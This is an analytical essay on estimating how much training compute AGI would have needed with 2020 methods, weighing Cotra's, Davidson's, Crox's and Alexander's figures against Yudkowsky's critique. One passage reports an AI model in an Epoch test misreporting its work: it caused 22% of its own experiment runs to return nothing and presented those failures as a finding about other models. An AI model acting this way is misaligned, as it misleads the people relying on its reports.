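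Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, where Cotra now works. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI automating its research.

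We can't read m off these numbers. They combine physical compute with better algorithms, and the conversion to compute depends on the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the gap above the floor shrinks as the 0.154th power of compute. Suppose the same exponent holds for OpenAI's code. A model with a loss of 0.76, which the company says produced a series of mathematical breakthroughs, would then be worth

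[(0.91 − floor) / (0.76 − floor)]^6.5

times as much effective compute as GPT-4. The result is 3 if the floor is zero, 19 if it is 0.5 and 270 if it is 0.65. OpenAI expects models to reach 0.68, so the floor should be below that, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

The figures for earlier years are also hard to reconcile with a steady m. The fitted line falls by less than 0.1 between 2022 and early 2026, about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yet models became much more useful during those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.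 Progress in those years therefore looks slow when measured by the loss but fast when measured by benchmark scores.

### Crox's update of Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model of AI progress. The original interactive version had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Crox used about 12-fold, because he estimated from Epoch AI's figures that physical training compute was growing 4- to 5-fold a year and algorithms were improving 3-fold a year. This change alone moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034.

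He also changed the requirement itself, with a method that doesn't use the brain at all. He estimated how much work existing models could automate, and added the distance that Davidson's model puts between that share and 100%. The steps were:

1. The best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had used about 1e27 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.
2. He guessed that they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, with plausible values from 1% to 10%.
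3. Davidson's central estimate is that going from 1% to 20% takes 2 OOMs, and going from 20% to 100% takes 4 more.
4. On that scale, 2.5% is about 0.6 OOMs above 1%, which leaves 5.4 OOMs.
5. The requirement is therefore 1e27 × 10^5.4, or about 2e32 FLOP.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, adjusting for algorithms two years older raises this to about 2e33 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is close to Cotra's genome estimate and 2 to 3 orders of magnitude below Davidson's median.

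Together, the new requirement and the faster growth gave a date of late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios outside the interactive model and allowed for slower progress, since investors were unlikely to keep increasing their spending at the same rate. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, 2026 in the aggressive one and 2035 in the conservative one. He summarised the result as around 2030.

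Crox's method has an advantage over the biological anchors because it starts from systems that exist. Its weak point is the 5.4 OOMs. Davidson thinks the distance from 20% to 100% alone could be anywhere from 1 to 8 OOMs, and Crox's conservative scenario, which assumes a wider gap and only 1% of tasks automated, puts the requirement at 1e35 FLOP. The 2.5% is also a guess, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data, but it matters less because starting from 1% or 10% would change the answer by only 0.6 or 0.9 OOMs.

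### Reconciling the growth figures

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander relies on Crox's work but gives different totals. He says that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, and that Cotra and Davidson had expected a factor of 3.6.

Alexander and Crox give nearly the same figure for actual growth. Alexander multiplies 3.6 for physical compute by 3.0 for algorithms, which comes to 1.03 OOMs a year. Crox multiplies about 4 by 3, which comes to 1.08.

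The figures for expected growth differ more. Multiplying the yearly gains that Cotra assumed after 2025 in spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithms gives

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4,

which is close to Crox's 2.5. Her headline date points the same way. Starting from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020, growth of 2.5 times a year reaches her median of 1e35 in about 2049, and she forecast 2050. Growth of 3.6 times a year would reach it in about 2041. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the actual growth in physical compute, so he may have put that number in the wrong place. It could instead describe the early 2020s, when Cotra expected spending to rise faster than it would later.

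The choice between Alexander's and Crox's numbers affects how much of the error comes from algorithms. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress by about 0.36 OOMs a year. That is about three quarters of the total shortfall with Alexander's numbers (0.47 OOMs a year), but only a little over half with Crox's (0.68). The rest comes from physical compute, which also grew faster than forecasters had assumed.

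Alexander then says that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but this omits half of the update. The faster growth alone gives late 2034, and Crox reached 2030 only by also cutting the requirement by almost 4 orders of magnitude. The retrospective therefore understates how wrong the original requirement was when it attributes nearly all of the error to algorithmic progress.

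A simple extrapolation does support Alexander. If effective compute kept growing 10.7 times a year, it would reach 1e35 FLOP in about 2031, with no change to the requirement. But the largest run of 2031 would then use about 1e30 physical FLOP. Crox expected the supply of energy to become a serious constraint at about 1e29 and data at about 1e30, and thought growth could continue at its recent pace only until around 2030. So developers would probably meet the requirement that soon only if it were lower or algorithms improved even faster.

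In August 2022, two years after her draft and long before either of these reviews, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040.

### Do METR's time horizons rule out short horizons?

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. When Alexander wrote, the best models had time horizons of hours, approaching a day. He concluded that Cotra's "seconds" estimate "is ruled out", because models could already do tasks that take people seconds but were not AGI.

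This confuses effective horizon length, which is a property of training, with the length of the tasks a finished model can do. A carpenter whose teacher corrected every cut had a short training horizon, but can still spend a month building a staircase.

Language models learned in a similar way. They get most of their training signals from predicting the next token, which takes a person about a quarter of a second to read. Suppose that a developer adds reinforcement learning on hour-long tasks, with one verdict at the end of each, and that these take up a tenth of the model's total experience. For every hour-long task, the model also reads nine hours of text, which gives it about 130,000 signals. The average horizon is then

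36,000 seconds / 130,000 signals ≈ 0.28 seconds,

hardly longer than without the long tasks. If a model trained like this can do a day's work, then a short training horizon has been enough for tasks that are thousands of times longer. METR's results are therefore evidence in favour of the short-horizon estimate.

A benchmark from April 2026 extends the point to longer tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data without help, a task the benchmark's developers believe would take a human engineer weeks. Copying an existing program is a favourable case because the copy can be repeatedly compared with the original, whereas running a company for weeks offers no such check. Long tasks with delayed and ambiguous feedback might still require long training signals, and METR's results provide little evidence about them.

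The short-horizon estimate would look doubtful if developers trained well past 1e31 FLOP in 2020 terms and still had no AGI. Grok 4 did not reach that amount even with m = 6. The projected run for 2026 exceeds it with m = 6 but not with m = 3. Even a failure at 1e32 would not rule out the estimate, because Cotra's short-horizon curve is so wide that about 40% of it lies above that amount.

Alexander also suggests that AI may need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it can greatly speed up its own development. He infers that all three of Cotra's horizons were wrong by at least an order of magnitude, but that this makes little difference in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. A month is about 80 times as long as her medium horizon and a twelfth of her long one, but it is still a task length, not a horizon in her sense. The choice of horizon also matters, since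 her short and long medians are 7 OOMs apart, which is nearly seven years of progress at growth of 10.7 times a year.

### Is any existing system AGI?

Davidson's definition of AGI covers about 100% of cognitive tasks, so a few ordinary tasks that no system can do are enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived.

Epoch AI looked for such tasks in its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. An editor or manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

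The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depends on judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

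The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. But Fable 5.1 usually made a basic chart correctly at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task. The organisation now partly automates making such charts.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, including the two that then led the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none of them met the standard for an employee either.

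Some users see the same models differently. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, has called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and "jagged AGI", meaning that it is far better than people at some things and worse at others. Anthropic claims that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which few professionals could do. But such achievements don't affect whether a system meets Davidson's definition, which depends on the tasks it does worst.

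They matter more for Cotra's target. A transformative model may have gaps as long as it makes the economy grow ten times faster. OpenAI says that transformative capabilities have already appeared in mathematics and cybersecurity, but by "transformative" it means a large change within those fields. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, and suggest that this may be because a person has to check and repair the output. No system has come near Cotra's standard either.

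### What the results so far imply about the requirement

If Grok 4 isn't AGI, the simplest conclusion is that the requirement is higher than Grok 4's training compute in 2020 terms. With m = 3, this would rule out roughly the lowest 13% of Cotra's combined distribution, as reconstructed earlier, and raise the median from 1e35 to about 2e36 FLOP. With m = 6, it would rule out about 20% and raise the median to about 1e37 FLOP.

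That conclusion is too strong. The experts in the hypothetical can experiment for years with the full amount of compute before the final run. A real company trains at the largest scale it can afford, often only once, and releases the result within months. It also wants a product that customers can afford to use, which may not be the most capable system the compute could produce. If a company with enough compute for AGI would have only a 50% chance of building it, then a company's failure should halve the odds that its compute was enough. With m = 3, the probability that Grok 4's compute would have sufficed falls from 13% to 7%, and the median rises only to about 4e35.

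Kokotajlo's median of 3e29 is more open to doubt. With m = 3, Grok 4 was 0.4 OOMs below it, and a run of the projected size in 2026 would be 0.7 OOMs above it. A forecaster who shares his median and accepts that rate should have given slightly better than even odds that such a run would be enough. One failure would hardly refute the estimate, but it will become less plausible if several larger runs also fail.

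The models' abilities may justify lowering the high estimates. Models trained mostly on short signals now complete long tasks, so the long-horizon network deserves less weight than Cotra gave it. The short-horizon median is 7 OOMs below the long-horizon one, and the weights of her six estimates add up to 90%. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from the long-horizon estimate to the short-horizon one therefore lowers her average exponent by 7 × 10/90, or about 0.8, which more than offsets the smaller of these increases.

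Crox's method offers a rough check with 2026 models. Epoch AI's staff found that a model could usually do one of 12 tasks, or about 8%. If that share held for all cognitive work, and the model had used 1.6e30 FLOP in 2020 terms (with m = 3), the remaining gap on Davidson's scale would be about 4.6 OOMs, and the requirement would be 6e34 FLOP. With m = 6, the same calculation gives 4e36. Twelve tasks at one research organisation are a poor sample of the economy. Davidson also allows a year of engineering to fit AI to each task, which would raise the share and lower the estimate. If the true share were 20%, the requirement would be about 2e34 with m = 3 and 1e36 with m = 6.

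## Whether the quantity is well defined

Every estimate so far assumes that some definite amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods. Perhaps no amount would have been. Even if some amount would have sufficed, it may be unclear which ideas count as 2020 methods, how to convert the compute used in a later training run into the equivalent amount with those methods, and whether the human brain is useful evidence for the estimate.

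### Whether any amount would have been enough

Strictly speaking, some amount of compute would probably have sufficed. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* gives the example of a program that plays Go by searching every possible game. Such a program needs almost no understanding of Go, but it needs far more compute than exists. A programmer with no idea how to build AGI could likewise try every program as long as the human genome (7.5e8 bytes). But the number of such programs has about 1.8 billion digits, and someone would still need a test to recognise the right one. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), note that algorithmic progress includes the step from brute-force search to a method that works at all, and that measuring such steps can give an astronomical number that means little.

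The serious objection is that 2020 methods would have needed an absurd amount of compute, far beyond even the evolution estimate. Karnofsky often hears a version of this objection from critics, who say that modern methods can't teach a model everything a person can do, however large the model or long the training, because people reason in ways that trial and error doesn't reproduce. On this view, AI systems recognise patterns without understanding anything.

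Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more testable claim in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He guessed that if someone enlarged the exact GPT design to the size Cotra had calculated for a human-level model, its error would probably level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, which didn't exist yet.

Karnofsky doubts that understanding differs deeply from very good pattern recognition, since people's reasoning also tends to break down in unfamiliar situations. He adds that the critics haven't defined true reasoning well enough to predict which tasks AI would find hard. He also thinks researchers might supply whatever is missing within a few decades. That last reply supports a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but not an estimate of the 2020 requirement, which assumes only the methods known in 2020.

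The evidence since then favours Karnofsky. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that the scaling laws have mostly held, and OpenAI's models were still getting better at predicting text in 2026. But developers have changed the GPT-3 design and added a lot of reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's guess directly. The training runs were also far smaller than 1e35 FLOP, and the steady improvement so far could still level off before that scale.

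Cotra allows for a missing idea by giving a 10% probability to all six of her estimates being too low. One participant in an online discussion of her report took this to mean that basically no amount of compute would be enough, not even 1e70 FLOP. Her section on algorithms, which Alexander's retrospective reproduces, distinguishes steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which makes a previously impossible training run broadly feasible. Her halving time of two to three years describes only steady improvement.

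Davidson leaves less room for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough. He gives a 4% probability to needing more compute than evolution used, and that 4% must include this possibility unless his framework, which relies on current approaches, already assumes that some amount would be enough.

Let q be the probability that no amount of compute would have been enough. The probability that any given amount would have been enough then can't exceed 1 − q. On the earlier reconstruction of Cotra's distribution, the median is about 1e35 FLOP if q is 10% and about 1e40 FLOP if q is 40%. If q is above 50%, there is no median, so someone who thinks 2020 methods probably lacked something essential can't answer the forecasters' question with a number.

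### Running out of data and places to practise

Compute is also useless without data to train on. A reader who had worked on language benchmarks raised this in the discussion below Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought developers were lucky with GPT-3 because ordinary text already contains the next word the model has to predict. Text may not contain enough information to teach harder skills. For example, a physics textbook prints the answers to its exercises, so a model that understood physics could predict them slightly better, but nobody knew whether that small advantage was enough to teach a model physics. The only upper bound he could suggest for a sufficient dataset was something like the complete history of the Earth since life began.

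Another reader answered that money can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute could spend $1 billion more to employ 2,000 professionals full time for five years at $100,000 a year. But together they would work only about 7e10 seconds. Cotra's central network needs 6.5e14 training signals, so even at one signal per second they would produce about 1/9,000 of the data. They would have to build games, simulators or automatic graders to generate the rest.

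The second reader also pointed out that people become intelligent with little data. The first replied that evolution had prepared the infant brain to learn from a lifetime of experience, while a transformer starts without that preparation.

A defender of Cotra's report agreed with much of this and thought data and environments could plausibly be a major obstacle. The defender still expected developers to overcome it, for two main reasons. The defender argued that much of what makes human life demanding is competition with other people, and AI systems could compete with one another. Developers would also have several decades, far longer than the experts in the hypothetical.

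Cotra and Davidson don't count data as a separate obstacle, so their figures estimate how much compute would have sufficed if the experts also had everything they needed to train on. The reader who gave 5% to data being a severe bottleneck, as part of Cotra's 10%, was answering a different question. If the experts have to find the data themselves, the probability that no amount of compute would be enough is higher, perhaps much higher, because more compute can't directly replace a missing training environment.

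### What counts as a 2020 idea

Reasoning models are a good test case for deciding what counts as a 2020 method. Developers train them by giving a language model problems with answers that a program can check. They let the model write out its working at length, and use reinforcement learning to favour the working that led to correct answers. Such models became prominent in 2024 with OpenAI's o1.

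The main ingredients of a reasoning model existed by 2020. GPT-3 was a language model, AlphaStar was trained with reinforcement learning, and Cotra already expected developers to improve language models with ratings from customers. But nobody had combined them, and it took the industry about four years to do it.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander counts only two sharp changes in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that models could complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers started having models use much more compute to answer. He doesn't consider the second change large enough to be the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted, though one of his critics disagrees with him about how new it was.

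The critic thinks it is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Developers could also use extra compute in a new way, by having models reason at greater length. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a hundred times as much training compute goes into a model ten times as large, which needs ten times as much compute to produce each word. If a developer's compute for running models has also grown a hundredfold, the larger model can generate ten times as many words of reasoning. The critic argues that this changed the relationship between compute and performance that Cotra's forecast relied on.

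The critic concedes that the change felt less like a new paradigm than the move to the transformer did. The critic still thinks it explains much of the recent speed-up, while Alexander doubts that it was a major cause of the error in Cotra's forecast. How the change is classified affects the 2020 requirement. If GPT-5 was as large an advance as earlier generations, reasoning and other new methods made up for at least 1 OOM of missing training compute. Davidson's estimate of how much training compute extra running compute can replace suggests that excluding reasoning models from 2020 methods might raise the requirement by 1 to 3 OOMs. The increase could be far larger if predicting text never teaches a model to carry out a long project, because then no amount of training compute would be enough without reinforcement learning.

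Another reader thought the gain would be hard to repeat. He estimated that having models think for longer had given developers about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person. He also estimated that reinforcement learning on language models is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than the initial training on text.

The experts would probably have discovered reasoning models within five years, but it is less clear whether they would have done so within two. Reinforcement can begin only when a model sometimes solves a problem unaided, and with the compute in the hypothetical they could have trained such a model almost immediately. Carl Shulman, quoted in *Biological Anchors*, thinks researchers generally develop new paradigms once they have enough compute to tinker with them. On that view, researchers spent much of the four-year delay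 waiting for enough compute.

Other ideas are harder to classify. Nobody can say whether researchers with unlimited compute in 2015 would have invented the transformer by 2017 or 2020. A stricter definition would allow only methods published by the end of 2020. That would be easier to apply, but it would raise the compute requirement by excluding what any competent team would have learned from a few months of experiments.

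### A gain that depends on scale

Effective compute assumes that better algorithms multiply the value of every FLOP by the same factor, however large the training run. Yudkowsky argued that if the compute needed halves every two to three years, 2017 methods should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. A program built with 2006 technology should also have been able to play professional Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo. He found this implausible because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks with more than a few layers.

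Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) bear on the first of these cases. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same error. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a factor of 2 was much too low, but the factor is still finite.

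They also removed modern components from a small transformer, such as its normalisation or its method of tracking word order. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains overlapped, so making all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9, while the separate gains multiply to 21.7. A transformer without the main improvements since 2017 got better with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one. The large gains that grew with scale came from the transformer itself and from the balance of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

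*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took that estimate as their starting point and could account for a factor of 3,360 at 2023 compute levels, including factors of 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers and 3.7 from better balancing model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes make up 88% of the gain they could account for.

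The starting point matters a great deal here, because experts in 2020 already had the transformer. Measured from the transformer instead of the LSTM, the gain by 2023 is only

3,360 / 352 ≈ 9.5,

or about 1.45 times a year from 2017. That is closer to Cotra's rate of 1.3 than to the 3 that Epoch AI estimates. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data (a factor of up to 3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.68) because the estimates were too uncertain. Including both raises the rate to about 1.9. At 1.45 a year, Grok 4's training run is equivalent to about 3e27 FLOP with 2020 methods, compared with 1e29 at 3 times a year.

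This calculation leaves out improvements that companies kept secret and everything developers learned about reinforcement learning after 2023. It also rests on experiments with transformers of at most 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3. So the lower rate is not well established, and neither is the assumption that the rate of progress since 2012 applies to a comparison that starts in 2020.

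### What a changing gain does to the 2020 requirement

Suppose someone invents a method after 2020 that makes each FLOP worth 10 in a training run of 1e23 FLOP, but 1,000 in a run of 1e29. The gain rises by 2 OOMs while compute rises by 6, so for a run of X FLOP with the new method,

gain = 10 × (X / 1e23)^(1/3).

| FLOP with the new method | Gain | FLOP needed with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | 10 | 1e24 |
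| 1e26 | 100 | 1e28 |
| 1e29 | 1,000 | 1e32 |
| 1e35 | 100,000 | 1e40 |

If a company trains AGI with 1e29 FLOP, the requirement with 2020 methods is at most 1e32 FLOP. A researcher who measured a tenfold gain in a small experiment, at 1e23 FLOP, would put that requirement at 1e30 FLOP. Someone who divided a correct 2020 requirement of 1e32 FLOP by the same tenfold gain would expect the new method to need 1e31 FLOP, a hundred times too much. If training compute kept growing at its recent rate of 4.4 times a year, that forecast would be about three years late.

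The 2020 requirement doesn't depend on later inventions, so it remains meaningful even if the gain from them changes with scale. But a changing gain makes the requirement much harder to compare with real training runs, because forecasters have to measure the gain near the scale at which they intend to use it, and nobody can train with 2020 methods at 1e32 FLOP.

In computer chess, the amount of compute that better algorithms save depends on the level of play being compared. In a comment that *Biological Anchors* quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute, but the old algorithms basically can't reach the 2015 level of play, however fast the computer. Another commenter, Mark Xu, explained that each algorithm has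 a range of compute in which adding more helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range. If 2020 methods stopped improving with more compute before they reached AGI, no amount of compute would have been enough in 2020, and the gain from later methods would be infinite.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) replaces the single multiplier with an extreme alternative. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, both in suitable units. The usual formula for capability is A × T, and the alternative is

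capability = min(A, T) × T.

With T = 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it further has no effect until compute grows. The paper also suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up and needed them. If so, experts given 1e35 FLOP in 2020 would have looked for methods that suit that much compute, and the estimate of the 2020 requirement should already include some of the gains that depend on scale.

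Studies disagree on whether gains grow with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether the exponents in the scaling laws had changed over time and concluded that any change was negligible. But that study compared existing models, and the newest of these also tend to be the largest, which makes it hard to distinguish a gain that grows with compute from one that grows with time. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem, but they use very small models.

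### Selection bias

Estimates based on existing models have another weakness. Researchers calculate how much of the improvement in models comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms, much as economists measure productivity. This requires knowing how much a model improves with extra compute, which researchers estimate partly by comparing models from the same year. If the companies with the most compute also have better or worse algorithms than the others, the comparison overstates or understates the effect of compute.

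Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and a company with ten times as much compute as its rivals also has algorithms 1.6 times as good. A researcher who doesn't know about the company's better algorithms will think that a tenfold increase in compute has a 16-fold effect. The researcher will then credit too much of each year's improvement to compute and conclude that algorithms improve only about twofold a year.

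The opposite happens if companies short of compute work harder on efficiency. If the company with ten times the compute has algorithms 1.6 times worse, the same method gives an improvement of about 5.6× per year. A small bias within each year can therefore nearly double the estimate.

Whitfill (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, argues that correcting for this kind of bias might reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude, though the evidence for that correction is weak and speculative. If the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 were reduced by that much, the average yearly factor would fall from about 2.5 to 2.0. Over the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, this would change the conversion to 2020 terms by only about half an order of magnitude, which is less than the effect of measuring progress from the transformer instead of the LSTM.

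### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

Yudkowsky thinks the arrival of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute AGI takes at each level of knowledge. The 2020 training requirement is the compute AGI would take at the 2020 level of knowledge. So he doesn't deny that the quantity exists, but he thinks we know almost nothing about it and can't infer it from biology.

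His main argument is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, so comparing their FLOP should be just as useless. In his view, the FLOP comparison seems more reasonable only because we know less about how chips and brains compute than about how they use energy, and ignorance about brains doesn't cancel out ignorance about AI.

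Yudkowsky also points to earlier failures. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second and predicted strong AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but AGI did not arrive. Someone later added up the computation in evolution and got about 1e43 operations. Cotra then estimated the compute needed to train a network. Each forecaster corrected the previous one's choice of quantity, but he believes they all made the same underlying mistake.

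Karnofsky answers the energy argument in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, AI had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and there were no better measure. He thinks conditions like these hold for computation. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's software than its energy use.

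Karnofsky also replies that Cotra's estimate is meant as a soft upper bound. By the time someone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, someone may well have found that route to AGI or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky had already argued that brute force probably wouldn't work at all, in which case there would be no quantity to bound. Karnofsky thinks something close to it probably would work, given decades of further innovation. So they disagree mainly about whether 2020-style methods keep improving with scale, and the evidence since 2021 supports Karnofsky on that. But the experts in the hypothetical wouldn't have those decades of innovation.

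In the comments, a reader objected that Karnofsky had missed the point, which was that evolution and human research search for intelligence so differently that we may learn nothing about one from the effort the other needed. A defender of the report replied that even if two processes are very different, we can still guess that the more intelligent one needs no more computation.

*Biological Anchors* illustrates Yudkowsky's objection with a Victorian scientist who sees the Moon travel through space and concludes that ships will too once they are that large. He extrapolates the growth of ships and predicts space travel in 2052. Alexander answers that compute, unlike the size of a ship, can partly replace understanding, for instance by rerunning evolution. A simpler difference is that training with more compute has made AI better at a wide range of tasks, while building longer ships brought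 no one closer to space.

That difference justifies measuring progress in FLOP, but it doesn't show how many FLOP AGI needs. Cotra estimates that number by comparison with the brain, but there is little evidence that AI systems and animals with similar amounts of computation have similar abilities.

A thought experiment suggests that the brain's FLOP/s is still some evidence about the 2020 requirement. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that the brain performs 1e25 FLOP/s instead of 1e15. Most people would raise their estimate of the requirement at least a little, because evolution would have needed far more computation to produce intelligence than they thought. They should leave it unchanged only if brains and AI had nothing to do with each other. Cotra's formula raises the requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude for every order of magnitude in the brain's FLOP/s, while Yudkowsky's argument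 implies no change. The right adjustment seems to lie between these, so Cotra's distribution should probably be wider than the biological inputs alone suggest.

Yudkowsky is confident that a sufficiently skilled builder could match the brain with fewer FLOP/s, partly because chips can perform a long series of steps far faster than neurons, which rarely fire more than 200 times a second. On that view, the brain's FLOP/s are an upper bound on what a well-designed mind needs to run. The bound doesn't apply to training, or to 2020 methods, which may use computation much less efficiently.

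In 2022, Cotra's report slightly persuaded Alexander, because designed systems are usually within a few orders of magnitude of natural ones and compute seems to drive progress fairly reliably. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he wrote that Cotra had been largely right that progress would be smooth and measurable, but he still couldn't tell whether her weighted average of anchors was close by design or by luck.

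### How much error a Fermi estimate can absorb

A Fermi estimate multiplies several rough guesses to get an answer that is usually more accurate than the roughness of the guesses would suggest. For example, someone can estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States from the population, how often people buy cars, how long a sale takes, how many hours a salesperson works and how many salespeople a dealership employs. The method works because guesses that are too high tend to offset guesses that are too low.

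The critic who disputed Alexander's account of reasoning models argues that Cotra's inputs are too uncertain for this. If five independent guesses are each typically off by a factor of 2, or 0.3 OOMs, the error in the product is about

√5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.67 OOMs,

or a factor of between 4 and 5. If each is off by a factor of 1,000, the error is √5 × 3 ≈ 6.7 OOMs, a factor of about 5 million. The total spread of 5.7 OOMs calculated earlier for the 2020 requirement corresponds to five guesses that are each off by a factor of about 350.

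Even this assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't in Cotra's formula. The critic adds that a single factor can ruin the result if its error has no limit, as would be the case if no amount of compute were enough. Averaging several anchors helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the method of choosing them is unsound. The critic took the inclusion of nematodes as a sign that the method was unsound.

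One reader faced a similar problem in 2015, when his employer asked him to estimate the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart, so he refused to publish a number. Instead, he explained why no useful estimate was possible and described how the company could respond to different outcomes.

Yudkowsky also suspects that uncertain inputs let forecasters arrive at whatever date sounds reasonable. He cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's did. In his reply, Karnofsky disputes how well past forecasts fit the rule. Another forecaster put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median date of around 2030. When a critic asked why he didn't admit that his intuition had come first, he replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

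The best defence of such a rough estimate is that a large error in FLOP can be a modest error in time. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, as it recently has on Alexander's figures, an error of 5.7 OOMs amounts to about five and a half years. Someone deciding how urgently to prepare for AGI could still use an estimate with that margin. But if growth slowed to a factor of 3.6 a year, the rate Alexander says Cotra expected, the same error would be about ten years.
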